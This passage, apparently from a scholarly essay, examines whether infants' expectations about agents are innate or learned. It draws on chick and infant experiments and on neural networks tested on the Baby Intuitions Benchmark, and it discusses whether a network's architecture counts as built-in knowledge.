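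Another reply is that a trained model corresponds at best to an adult, while claims about innateness concern the learner before training. *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, a 2025 contribution to the same debate, distinguishes an adult's grammar from the device that enabled the child to acquire it. Following the linguist Marco Baroni, Hao (2025) notes in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* that even an untrained network is not a blank slate.

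Hao doubts that this kind of evidence can settle the dispute, partly because linguists ask people whether a sentence is acceptable, whereas a language model only ranks sentences by probability. A model can rank a correct sentence above an incorrect one without ruling the incorrect one out. This objection mostly doesn't apply to research on agents, because infant studies also make comparisons, measuring how long infants look at each of two outcomes.

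### What a fair comparison would require for agents

Warstadt and Bowman explain when a model's success carries over to children. If a model learns something with no advantage over a child in data or abilities, and perhaps some disadvantages, then a child's situation must be sufficient for learning it too. This assumes that the child's extra advantages can only help. The model can be unrealistic as long as it has no advantage over a child, and it is much easier to take advantages away from a model than to give it everything a child has.

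The first advantage to remove from the network is extra experience. Liu, Brooks and Spelke tested infants with an average age of 108 days. At twelve waking hours a day, an infant that age would have been awake for about 1,300 hours, though the true figure is lower because newborns sleep more than twelve hours a day. A one-year-old has been awake for up to about 4,400 hours. The amount of experience a network should be allowed therefore depends on the age at which infants pass the test. A network that needs 4,000 hours might be a fair model for infants' expectations about the circle that jumps over the obstacle, but not for an expectation found at three months.

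By this measure, some existing networks are well within the limit. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, trained a network on 194 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, equivalent to about 16 waking days. But the child was 6 to 31 months old during the recordings, and infants pass several of the tests before 6 months, so the footage is unsuitable for studying how a three-month-old could have learned to pass them.

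Hours are also a crude measure of experience. Orhan and colleagues trained another network on 1,330 hours of YouTube clips, about as long as a three-month-old has been awake. The clips show 700 kinds of action, including playing poker and ironing hair, which is far more variety than any infant has seen. But variety may matter less than one would expect, because a network trained on a 200-hour sample of the clips was no better at later recognising actions than one trained on the one child's footage.

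Infants move their heads, cry, get picked up and (from about four or five months) reach for things, while a network trained on video does none of this. This disadvantage makes a success more impressive. However, head-camera footage depends partly on the child's own actions, because the child was pointing the camera. If babies turn towards moving people by instinct, that instinct has already selected what the network learns from.

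The training used no labels, which would also have been an unfair advantage. Orhan and colleagues hid 90% of each clip and had the network fill in the missing parts. To test it, they adjusted the whole network on 10 or 50 labelled examples of every action. Before this step, its internal representations showed little grouping by action. After training on 50 examples of each action, the network had the right label among its five best guesses 36% of the time for actions whose verbs most 30-month-olds can say, against 3% by chance. This is good evidence that the footage contains useful information about actions, but not that the network has expectations about agents. Infants show such expectations without any lessons, and it is possible to recognise an action without expecting anything about its goal. A fairer test would use the network's prediction errors directly.

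Warstadt and Bowman also list abilities in which networks have an advantage over humans, such as numerical precision and a larger working memory. Video networks have at least the numerical precision. Bowers, in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that networks and children differ so much in training and resources that successes with head-camera video or child-sized amounts of text do not count against innate knowledge of language. He may be right about the existing studies, but mismatches that put a network at a disadvantage do not weaken the evidence from its success.

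The grammar experiments suggest two more precautions. The first is to include a simple model that cannot represent goals, as a counterpart to the four-word model, and check that it fails. If people in the training videos mostly walk in straight lines, a network could pass an efficiency test by assigning straight lines a higher probability. The second is to remove the direct evidence by cutting every scene in which someone goes around an obstacle from the training videos, then test whether the network still predicts a direct path once the obstacle is gone.

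### Why learnable does not mean learned

If a network met all these conditions and passed, premise 3 would be false, and nobody could argue that infants' expectations *must* be innate because infants have seen too little to learn them. The expectations could still be innate. Warstadt and Bowman make the same point about their own method, writing that a child born with some crucial piece of knowledge is better off than one who has to acquire it, even if both could learn it.

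Margolis and Laurence give three reasons why evolution might make something innate even if it could be learned. It may be too important to leave to a less reliable process. Learning it may be too slow or too dangerous, as with avoiding cliffs. Or searching through all the possibilities may take too much effort when a learner could choose between two.

They also describe a case where this has happened. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels away from other squirrels and without any solid objects to handle. When he finally gave them nuts, they performed the whole burying routine, scratching at the solid floor and then patting down earth that wasn't there. Wild squirrels can watch each other bury nuts all the time. A network trained on footage of them could presumably learn to predict the routine, but its success would not show how squirrels acquire it. Kodner and colleagues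 compare language models to aeroplanes, which also reveal little about how birds fly.

A successful network should still make someone less confident in nativism about agents if they held it mainly because of the poverty of the stimulus. Margolis and Laurence would change their view less, because they have other arguments. One is that many animals have learning systems specialised for one task, and humans are animals. Rats that fall ill after drinking flavoured water learn to avoid the taste, even if the illness comes hours later, but they ignore sights and sounds that would have predicted it equally well. If the rats get an electric shock instead, they can learn from the sights and sounds, as long as the shock follows within seconds. So even a learned trait can depend on innate structure specific to a domain.

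### Chicks hatched in the dark

Chicks are better subjects than human babies for finding out whether an animal learns something. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of research on animacy, points out that chicks can stay in complete darkness from hatching until the test.

Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched 765 chicks this way. Two hours after hatching, each chick walked on a treadmill in the dark for half an hour, because earlier work had found such activity crucial for innate predispositions to develop. It then spent six minutes in an 80-centimetre runway with a different animation at each end, the first things it had ever seen. Every animation consisted of 13 points of light, and in one the points followed the joints of a walking hen.

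The chicks spent more time near the hen than near the same points rotating as a rigid object or near points moving at random. But they did not prefer the hen to a scrambled version, in which each point moved exactly as before but from a different starting position, so that human viewers no longer saw a hen. They also did not prefer it to a walking cat, a potential predator. Each comparison used a different group of 95 or 100 chicks. Vallortigara and colleagues conclude that chicks are drawn to semi-rigid motion, where some points keep a fixed distance from each other while others do not, as happens when a vertebrate moves its limbs.

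Other experiments add to the list of cues. In Regolin (2010), *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*, chicks with no visual experience preferred an object that moved by itself to one that moved because something had hit it. The MIT Press Reader's *Born Knowing* adds that such chicks are attracted to objects that suddenly speed up. However, *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues, 2023) reports a null result for another plausible cue, stable body orientation.

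Learning from sight cannot explain these preferences, so at least one vertebrate species has an innate bias towards things that move like animals. The evidence for humans is similar but weaker. When the first chick studies appeared, infants were known to prefer biological and self-propelled motion only from around four to six months, by which age they could have learned to. Researchers have since found that human newborns are sensitive to self-propelled motion, and *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder* lists sudden changes of speed as another cue that works for both newborns and chicks. The newborns in these studies may have been a couple of days old and have already seen people, but they had much less time to learn than the older infants.

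The chicks, however, have a preference about what to approach. A chick that walks towards a self-moving object may have no expectation about whether the object will keep its goal or take the short way round a wall. Vallortigara and colleagues themselves propose that one system directs the young animal's attention to the right class of objects and another learns what those objects are like. A rough bias is enough to start this learning, because a chick usually meets its mother before it meets a predator.

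If human infants work the same way, they could learn what to expect of agents, with an innate bias selecting what they learn from. By Margolis and Laurence's standard, that would still be nativism, provided that the bias is specific to animals and not a side effect of a general preference for complicated motion. They also mention a study showing that newly hatched chicks can represent a partly hidden object, which takes more than a bias in attention. This makes innate knowledge of objects in humans more plausible, but such knowledge is quite different from knowing that agents want things.

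### Giving infants experience, and testing them before they have it

Experimenters can give infants extra experience instead of withholding it, which is why the study by Sommerville, Woodward and Needham, in which infants wore Velcro-covered "sticky mittens", remains the best evidence for empiricism. A network's success shows at most that infants could learn something about agents, but the infants who wore the mittens seem to have actually learned something about them. Studies of older infants are consistent with this, because infants' progress in reaching and grasping predicts how well they understand the same actions in others.

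Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, raise two objections to the idea that the mittens training taught infants a new concept of goals. What the infants learned was too narrow, since it applied only if the other person wore the same mittens and touched the same toys. It was also too broad to have come from the training alone, because trained infants who saw someone reach over a barrier later looked longer if she kept making the same detour after the barrier had gone, although their own training had included no barriers. Liu and colleagues argue that the infants must already have had some understanding of efficient action, and that the mittens merely helped them apply it.

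They tested this on 152 three-month-olds who had received no training. The infants first watched a person reach over a barrier for a ball. The barrier was then removed, and she either reached straight for the ball or repeated the old curved path. When she picked the ball up with a gloved hand, infants looked about equally long at both reaches (18.0 seconds for the curved reach and 16.8 for the straight one). When her hand was bare, they looked slightly longer at the curved reach (9.7 seconds against 8.0). In a third experiment she only touched the ball, which lit up and made a soft sound, and the difference was clearer (15.4 seconds against 12.4).

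Two controls help interpret this result. When the barrier stood behind the ball from the start, so that the curved reach was never necessary, infants looked slightly longer at the straight reach. When the hand stopped just short of the ball and the light came on half a second later, infants no longer looked longer at the inefficient reach. Liu and colleagues repeated this comparison in another experiment and got the same result. Spelke uses this sort of evidence to support her claim that infants connect efficient action with causing a change.

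These experiments, like the later studies of infants who cannot yet reach, leave open the possibility that infants learn by watching. But if infants had only learned how hands usually move, we would expect them to do better with familiar events than with strange ones. Instead, they did worse when a person picked something up, which they see every day, and better when a ball lit up when touched, which they have probably seen very rarely. It would be informative to test whether a network trained on what infants see in their first three months also does better with the ball that lights up.

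## What networks trained on animated agents have learned

The networks that researchers have compared with infants so far learned about agents from cartoons rather than from what a baby sees. Most of the evidence comes from the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), a set of animated displays that Gandhi and colleagues made for both infants and models. The videos show a grid world from above, in which the agent, a simple shape, moves around black walls to reach other shapes. It has no eyes or limbs that would identify it as an agent.

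Each episode starts with eight familiarisation trials in which the agent behaves consistently, followed by a test trial that has an expected and an unexpected version. The preference task copies Woodward's reaching test. During familiarisation, the agent always goes to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places, and in the expected version the agent goes to the same object as before. A network gets the episode right if its prediction error is lower for the expected version, so guessing would score 50%.

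Gandhi and colleagues also supply 28,000 training episodes:

- In 10,000, the agent makes its way around the walls to the only object in the grid.
- In another 10,000, two objects lie right next to the agent, and it always picks the same one.
- In 4,000, a single object lies next to the agent, and a new agent takes over at some point.
- In the last 4,000, a green barrier surrounds the agent, which puts a key into a lock to remove the barrier and then goes to the object.

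The agents in these videos always act as expected. No video shows an agent crossing the grid to choose between two objects, so a network that passes the preference task must have combined what it learned about getting around walls with what it learned about choosing. The grammar experiments took a similar precaution by removing the direct evidence before the test. The efficiency task lacks this precaution, because 10,000 training episodes show agents taking efficient routes around walls.

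Infants are not at a disadvantage in the amount of training. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, put the longest episodes at about two minutes, so the whole training set lasts at most about 930 hours, while an eleven-month-old has been awake for up to 4,000. But the whole training set shows agents pursuing goals, while infants spend much of their waking time looking at other things.

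### Infants pass two of the six tasks

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) ran a preregistered experiment over Zoom with 58 eleven-month-olds, whose parents kept their eyes closed. Each of the six tasks included 47 to 49 of the infants.

The infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object in the preference task (p = 0.049), and when it kept taking a detour that was no longer necessary (p = 0.008). The first result is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but a smaller experiment had already found both effects. So eleven-month-olds seem to have both expectations about agents, and to apply them even to plain shapes seen from above.

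On the other four tasks, the infants' looking times did not differ significantly between the expected and unexpected outcomes. One of these tasks tests whether infants assume that a new agent shares the old agent's preference. They looked slightly longer at the expected outcome, perhaps because the new agent appeared only there. In another task, walls close off the preferred object and the agent goes to the other one. The infants may have taken the new layout for a different place, where the old preference no longer applied. They may have failed the task with the key because they had never used such a key and couldn't tell what it did. These explanations are plausible, but Stojnić and colleagues leave them for future experiments to test.

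In the remaining task, an agent made pointless detours from the start. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficiency even from this agent once its surroundings change. The evidence for this is thin. The infants' reaction to further detours was not significant on its own (p = 0.119), and the conclusion rests on there being no significant difference between that reaction and their reaction to an agent that had been efficient. With samples of this size, a real difference could easily go undetected.

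Eleven-month-olds pass only some of the six tasks, so a model with a perfect score on all six would resemble them less than a model that passed only two.

### How the models scored

Gandhi and colleagues tested three fairly simple networks. Each condenses the familiarisation trials into a summary of the agent and combines that summary with the current frame of the test trial. Two then predict the agent's next move, and the third predicts the whole next frame. Hein and Diepold later trained a video transformer. Their comparison also includes the hand-built model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022). The table gives Hein and Diepold's accuracy figures in per cent, next to the infants' results.

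| Task | Eleven-month-olds | Three simpler networks | Video transformer | Hand-built Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for an object | Pass | 26.3 to 48.3 | 82.1 | 99.7 |
| New agent | No clear difference | 48.2 to 50.3 | 49.1 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | No clear difference | 74.0 to 81.6 | 89.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient agent | Pass | 95.3 to 99.5 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| Inefficient agent | No clear difference | 50.1 to 73.8 | 29.5 | 96.6 |
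| Key and barrier | No clear difference | 67.0 to 79.9 | 92.6 | 98.5 |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built the concept of an agent into the Bayesian model, so the model did not learn it. Every agent in the model has preferences among objects and a level of efficiency, β. It picks a goal it can reach and plans a route there. The probability that it takes a particular step is proportional to exp(−β × E), where E is the total effort of reaching the goal by way of that step. Suppose a direct route takes 4 units of effort and a detour takes 6. An agent with β = 0 is equally likely to choose either, one with β = 1 takes the direct route 88% of the time, and one with β = 3 almost always does.

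The model estimates each agent's preferences and efficiency from the familiarisation trials. It counts a test trial as surprising if the trial requires a large change in these estimates or is very improbable given everything before it. The model is given the positions of all the objects, so it doesn't have to find them in an image, and it has the rules for keys and locks built in. Its score of 99.7% shows that a system with the right concept of an agent could pass the preference task. The networks test whether a learner could acquire that concept from the videos.

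Every model scored above 95% on the efficient-action task. The three simpler networks passed it but failed the preference task, so passing it evidently doesn't require much understanding of goals. A network can pass if it has learned that the moving shape takes the shortest open route to the object, which the training videos show thousands of times. An infant who passes has seen far less of this grid world, so they must be applying something innate or learned elsewhere.

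The preference task is more informative, and the simpler networks failed it in different ways. One scored 26.3%, well below chance. It had learned that agents return to the same place, although the training videos had shown agents choosing the same object in varied places. The other two scored close to 50% because they tended to predict that the agent would move to the closer object. Gandhi and colleagues observed this prediction in about 70% of trials.

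Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each of these three networks was from the infants across all six tasks. The distances ranged from 0.297 to 0.492, while a hypothetical model that found nothing surprising would have been only 0.143 away. Such a model would match the infants fairly well because they were close to indifferent on several tasks, so the scores on individual tasks are a better guide.

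### What the video transformer learned

The video transformer scored 82.1% and was the first network in this comparison to predict that agents keep their goals when objects move. It is tiny by current standards, with about 770,000 adjustable parameters and about 18 hours of training. It divides each frame into a 21-by-21 grid of patches and keeps only the three that have changed most since the previous frame. An attention mechanism, which weighs how relevant each patch is to the others, then relates the test trial to the familiarisation trials.

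This network had help finding the agent. Hein and Diepold trained it to predict the agent's next position as well as the next frame, so the training data identified the agent. Keeping only the patches that change most also helped, because the agent is almost the only thing that moves in these videos.

The position labels probably aren't essential, however. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) trained another transformer only to predict the pixels of the next frame, and this transformer scored 73.7% on the preference task. Its training also included additional videos made by the researchers, so the two networks are not strictly comparable, but the result is decent evidence that a network can learn the expectation without anyone marking the agent.

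Hein and Diepold then tested what their network relied on by removing one patch at a time from a familiarisation trial and measuring how much the result changed. In 53% of cases, the most important patch came from the last two frames, which makes sense because those frames show the agent reaching its object. The network also did almost as well after one familiarisation trial as after eight. One trial is enough in BIB because its agents always go to their preferred object.

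Other results look worse on inspection. The network scored 92.6% on the task with the key, but its predictions cast doubt on whether it understood what the key was for. In 47% of cases it predicted at least partly that the agent's first step would be onto the key, even when the key was on the other side of the grid. In the training videos the key had always been right next to the agent. The network also often predicted that the green barrier would vanish near the end of the episode, whether or not the agent had used the key. Li and colleagues' transformer apparently made a similar mistake, treating the barrier as something that fades after a certain number of frames. When the agent had to travel further to fetch the key, the transformer's accuracy fell to 21.4%.

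The 29.5% score for inefficient agents is less bad than it looks. Accuracy depends only on which of two errors is larger, not by how much, and here the two were almost equal. The network's lower layers responded differently to efficient and inefficient agents, but this difference almost disappeared in the higher layers, so the network predicted efficient movement from both. Hein and Diepold point out that this is closer to what the infants did than the answer the benchmark counts as correct.

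They also trained simple readouts to recover the positions of the agent, goal, key and lock from the network's internal activity, and concluded that it had implicitly learned to keep track of such categories. The result for the agent is not surprising, because the network's main task was to predict where the agent would be. Learning to track the goal would be more interesting, but the goal's position was harder to recover than the key's or the lock's in two of the network's three stages.

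### Telling agents from pushed objects

BIB does not test whether a network distinguishes agents from other things that move. Its videos contain no moving inanimate object to compare with the agent, so a network would pass the preference task even if it predicted that every moving shape returns to the same object. Woodward included this comparison by using her arm-sized object.

In Li and colleagues' videos, a shape stands near a rotating spinner. In one condition the shape starts moving by itself, like an agent, and in the other it moves only after the spinner hits it. In both conditions, it ends up at the same one of two objects each time. The objects then swap places, and a grey square hides how the shape starts moving. If the shape is an agent, it should go to the same object as before, even though that object has moved. If it is a pushed object, it should move in the same direction as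 before.

Their transformer scored 40.8% for agents and 53.5% for pushed objects, which means it favoured the old object in 40.8% of episodes with agents and 46.5% (100 − 53.5) of episodes with pushed objects. A network that distinguished the two would favour the old object often for agents and rarely for pushed objects. This one leaned slightly towards the old place in both conditions, and it favoured the old object slightly less often for agents than for pushed objects, the opposite of what it should do.

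This same network scored 73.7% on BIB's preference task. Adding a spinner and a grey square reversed its prediction about a self-moving shape, so the expectation it had learned was fragile and did not depend on whether the shape was an agent.

*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) suggests how hard it is to find this distinction without help. Treger and Ullman made short sequences of icons in which people and animals follow an object when it moves, while things like suitcases return to the same side. The opening frames show whether the actor can move by itself. A network that learned everything from these sequences at once predicted the next move with about 60% accuracy after 640 examples, and 85% with the largest training set. A second network learned separately, from 320 examples, to sort actors into animate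 and inanimate. With that label attached to each actor, it needed only 640 examples to predict almost perfectly. But Treger and Ullman had chosen the useful distinction for it, and finding that distinction may be the hardest part of the learning.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models account for an agent's beliefs. An agent always finds its goal object in the same one of two rooms, until another agent moves it to the other room. If the first agent sees the move (true belief), it should go to the new room. If it is away (false belief), it should go to the old one. The transformer scored 97.5% on true belief and 2.4% on false belief.

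These two scores add up to almost exactly 100% because the network predicted in nearly every episode that the agent would go to where the object really was, regardless of what the agent had seen. So the 97.5% is not evidence that the network represents true beliefs. Li and colleagues suggest that it may not have learned that walls can block an agent's view.

The pattern fits Csibra and Gergely's view that one-year-olds explain actions by goals and the actual situation, without attributing beliefs. An observer who did this would also get every true-belief episode right and every false-belief episode wrong. But so would a network that had only learned that agents end up next to their objects. Neither of the two agent expectations involves beliefs, so failing the false-belief test is not evidence that a network lacks them. On Li and colleagues' tests of helping and hindering, the transformer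 did somewhat better than chance, at 60.7% and 58.3%.

### Larger and newer models

These results come from small models of 2021 to 2024. In *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling set new records on three of BIB's five groups of tasks with another network from the same period. Their network represents the agent and its world as a graph, so it is unclear how much its designers had already built in. Nobody seems to have published BIB results for any of the large video or multimodal models of 2025 and 2026.

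The closest substitute is another experiment by Treger and Ullman, who showed short animations to 200 adults and eight commercial models that take both images and text. In each animation, a character such as a girl or a dog walks up to one of two objects, or a pendulum knocks a ball towards one of them. The objects then swap places, and the viewer picks which of two pictures is the likelier continuation. The table shows how often each viewer predicted a move to the old object, converted from the paper's accuracy figures in the same way as Li and colleagues' above.

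| Viewer | Person or animal | Pushed object | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 |
| Adults | 75% | 19% | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 |

With 100 videos in each condition, a difference of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. So the four older or lighter models show no sign of treating agents differently from pushed objects, while all four stronger ones clearly do. Claude Opus 4.6 usually predicted that even a person would return to the same side, and its 37% counts as a failure by Treger and Ullman's scoring. But it made this prediction far more often for pushed objects.

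These models did much better than Li and colleagues' transformer, but their results are weaker evidence about learning from observation. The actors were recognisable people and animals, so a model could use what it had already learned about girls and dogs. The models had also trained on enormous amounts of human writing, quite possibly including descriptions of Woodward's experiment.

Plain shapes remove the first of these advantages. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked nine leading models to describe animations of two triangles, shown as grids of 16 still frames. Other language models then rated how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5. When one triangle was coaxing or mocking the other, the models averaged 2.3, compared with 4.3 for adults in an earlier study. When one chased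 or followed the other, the models' scores were much closer to the adults'. So current models can describe simple shapes as pursuing goals, at least to some extent.

But Zhang and colleagues also reversed the order of the frames for four of the models, and the average scores hardly changed. This suggests that the models were responding to how the triangles were arranged rather than to which of them acted first. The use of still frames may partly explain this, since numbering the frames more clearly helped five of the nine models tell the kinds of animation apart.

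Earlier multimodal models had done poorly on a related task. The 2023 study *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* showed models of GPT-4V's generation pictures of an astronaut's route and asked them to judge how hard each terrain was to cross and how rewarding each package was. Their answers were only weakly related to people's.

Large networks trained on video alone would be a better comparison with infants, because they can take a violation-of-expectation test without answering questions in words. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that such networks can pass these tests when they concern physical events. Tests about agents would need a carefully chosen measure of surprise. Gandhi and colleagues used the error on the worst-predicted frame, which gave their networks higher scores. For Hein and Diepold's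 transformer, the average error over all frames mostly worked better, and it raised the score on the task with the key from 84.7% to 92.6%. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) evaluates video models with a localised form of the test. To pass a test about agents convincingly, a network would need to show a rise in error at the moment the agent heads for the wrong object.

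## Whether a network's architecture stands in for innate knowledge

If a large video network passed such a test, an empiricist would want to credit the videos, since nobody had programmed the network to expect anything of agents. But the network had an architecture (the arrangement of its parts and the connections between them) before it saw any videos, and a nativist can ask how much the architecture contributed to the result.

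### Same data, different rules

Baroni (2022), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, raises this problem for language models. Researchers who test networks on grammar often treat the untrained network as a blank slate, and infer that whatever it learns must be learnable without innate constraints. Baroni thinks this was perhaps fair for the simple networks of the 1980s, but modern networks have elaborate structures that differ greatly from one another. For example, a recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer takes in the whole sentence at once and uses attention to weigh each word against the others.

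His best evidence is an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni, who trained networks on just four examples. The right answers were b for the string aabaa, a for bbabb, a for aaaaa and b for bbbbb. The rules "give the middle letter" and "give the third letter" both fit all four examples. They give different answers for a longer string such as aaabaaa, where the middle letter is b and the third is a.

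Four widely used kinds of network received this same training. A transformer and a recurrent network with attention strongly favoured the middle letter, while a convolutional network and a recurrent network without attention strongly favoured the third. None had been instructed to use either rule, and adding attention to a recurrent network was enough to switch its preference from the third letter to the middle one. Baroni concludes that an untrained architecture is more like a theory of language than a blank slate, because it defines a space of possible grammars from which the training data select one.

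The same thing could happen with agents, because "the hand goes for the ball" and "the hand goes left" also fit the same evidence. This may partly explain why a video transformer passed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark's preference task when three simpler networks failed, although the transformer had other advantages.

One network's success cannot by itself support empiricism, because it shows only that the data were sufficient for a learner with that architecture. Another architecture might have learned something else from the same data. The success doesn't support nativism either, since a bias towards the middle letter contains no information about English, Italian or any other language. Yet this general bias does part of the job that Chomsky's followers assign to universal grammar. It leads the learner to a rule about structure where a rule about position would fit equally well.

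One way to make progress is to train many different architectures on the same videos. If they all learned to predict that agents keep their goals, the videos would explain most of the result. If only one kind did, its particular biases would be the first explanation to test. Researchers have rarely chosen architectures for this purpose. Baroni counted the grammar studies at a workshop on analysing networks and found that 12 of 13 used a standard recurrent network in 2018. In 2020, all nine used some form of transformer, and none gave a linguistic reason for the choice. The field had switched because transformers did better in practical applications. Cognitive scientists are therefore testing networks that engineers have already selected for working well on tasks people care about.

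### From a learning rule to a planner

The table lists kinds of built-in structure roughly from the most general, which would help a learner with almost anything, to the most specific, which would help only with agents.

| Built-in part | What it settles before training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | How the network changes after an error | Almost every network |
| Attention | Any part of the input may bear on any other | Hein and Diepold's video transformer |
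| Training objective | What the network has to predict | The next frame of a video |
| Readout | How to get an answer out of the trained network | Comparing prediction errors on two videos |
| Object slots | A scene consists of separate, lasting things | A network with a separate memory for each object |
| Planner with goals | Some things choose efficient routes to what they want | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' Bayesian model |

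The order is rough because designers can make most of these parts more or less specific. For instance, Hein and Diepold trained their network to predict both the next frame and the agent's next position, and the second objective is already about agents.

The psychologist Gary Marcus would claim nearly the whole table for nativism. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes

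cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. His test case is DeepMind's family of game-playing programs, which learned Go, and later chess and shogi, by playing against themselves. DeepMind described this as starting "tabula rasa". But its programmers had built in the rules of each game and a procedure for searching through possible moves and countermoves. For Go, they had also built in the fact that a position stays the same when someone rotates or reflects the board. They left this out for chess, where it isn't true.

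Buckner replies that Marcus is arguing against a view Locke and Hume did not hold. They denied that people have innate ideas, but they freely assumed innate faculties such as memory and imagination. Buckner calls this position "origin empiricism", and on his account it allows built-in parts that work across many domains. Tree search qualifies if it would be equally useful outside Go, but tuning the network's layers to the Go board is more suspect. Marcus considers convolution, which lets a network recognise a pattern wherever it appears, a prime example of innate structure. Buckner treats it like tree search, because it also suits many kinds of data that have nothing to do with space.

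Marcus and Buckner could agree on every fact about a network and still describe it differently, because Marcus asks how much machinery a learner needs in total, while Buckner asks how much of it concerns a particular subject. Buckner's question is the more useful one to ask about infants.

By Buckner's criterion, the learning rule, attention and frame prediction all count as empiricist. Object slots are harder to classify. Buckner places Spelke's core concepts towards the general end of nativism, and admits that one referee might call a view "slightly nativist" where another would call it "mostly empiricist".

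The planner supports the nativist's case, at least if it is used to interpret what other things do. In an email that Marcus quotes, Spelke writes that the core system for agents includes the variables of utility theory, which weighs the costs of an action against its rewards. This closely matches Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, which assumes that agents have preferences and avoid needless effort. AlphaZero's tree search is different because the program uses it to choose its own moves in a game. The search would be something like innate knowledge of agents if the program assumed, before any experience, that a shape moving around a grid was also searching for the best move.

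An architecture can also build in more than object slots but less than a planner. Marcus proposes ten innate elements for AI, including paths, obstacles, enduring individuals and a capacity for weighing costs and benefits. He adds that the ability to infer others' intentions perhaps belonged on the list too. A learner with only the original ten could represent that a shape took the easiest route around a wall, but it would still have to learn which things do this and that they keep their goals.

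### A network trained on what children see

The best recent example of how much a general bias can achieve comes from Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. Their Zero-shot World Model learns from pairs of video frames taken between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. "Zero-shot" means that it performs a task without having seen examples of that task. Training goes as follows:

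1. Divide each frame into 1,024 small squares.
2. Show the network the whole first frame, but only a random 10% of the squares in the second.
3. Have it predict the rest of the second frame, and adjust it to reduce the error in the pixels.

A tenth of the second frame is too little to show what things look like, so the network has to get their appearance from the first frame and use the visible squares to infer how the camera and the objects have moved. If one of these squares contains part of a cup's handle, the network can use it to locate the whole cup. After training, revealing 1% of the squares reduced the error on the hidden ones by 65%, and revealing 10% reduced it by 90%.

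The researchers then query the network by making a small change to its input and comparing its predictions with and without the change. To find where a point has moved, they add a white dot at that point in the first frame and see where the prediction changes most. To find an object's outline, they input a still picture and specify that one small patch has shifted while the corners of the picture have stayed still, which rules out camera movement as the cause. They count everything the network predicts will move with the patch as part of the same object.

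The training videos came from cameras on children's heads. One version of the network, BabyZWM, learned from 868 hours recorded by 34 children between about five months and five years old. Another learned from 132 hours recorded by a single child between 9 and 30 months old, and did about as well on most tasks.

Aw and colleagues tested the larger version on 100 pairs of photographs in which a hand moves something on a table. They showed the network where the hand had gone, and it had to predict what happened to the objects. Its prediction was closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture in at least 95% of cases. V-JEPA2, a video network with a different training objective, scored 37% after training on the same 868 hours. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first network was measured on pixels and V-JEPA2 on internal features. But V-JEPA2 reached 96% on its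 own measure when trained on its usual, far larger dataset, so the right built-in structure can evidently replace a lot of data.

To see which structure mattered, they retrained a smaller BabyZWM with 45% of the squares in each frame hidden, which leaves the same total number visible as hiding 90% of the second frame alone.

| Squares hidden in training | Points tracked correctly | Farther of two points identified (chance 50%) | Overlap with true outline of object (maximum 1) |
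|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of second frame only | 62% | 94% | 0.50 |
| 45% of each frame | 48% | 74% | 0.21 |
| 90% of each frame | 54% | 72% | 0.48 |

Both even versions lost about half of the original network's advantage over guessing at depth. The original network's scores also depended on the readout, falling to 53%, 87% and 0.42 when the researchers simply matched similar internal features across the frames.

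Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism", a term they trace to a 1996 book by Jeffrey Elman and others. On this view, the architecture, the learning algorithm and the readout procedures are innate, and experience supplies all the content. They suggest evolution may have wired the readouts into the brain as fixed circuits. They present their results as a challenge to nativists who think concepts themselves are innate.

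Despite its name, this is close to Buckner's empiricism. Marcus lists Elman among those who hold something like a blank-slate view. The main difference is the readouts. Each is a procedure for one task, and a moderate empiricist may not want many such procedures to be innate.

Aw and colleagues tested motion, depth, objects and simple physics, but not goals or efficient paths. Their most relevant finding about agents is that when the network predicted how an object would move, its deeper layers gave far more attention to the squares showing a hand than to the background or to random squares. The researchers describe the hand as the "causal agent", but caution that attention is only an indirect sign of what a network computes.

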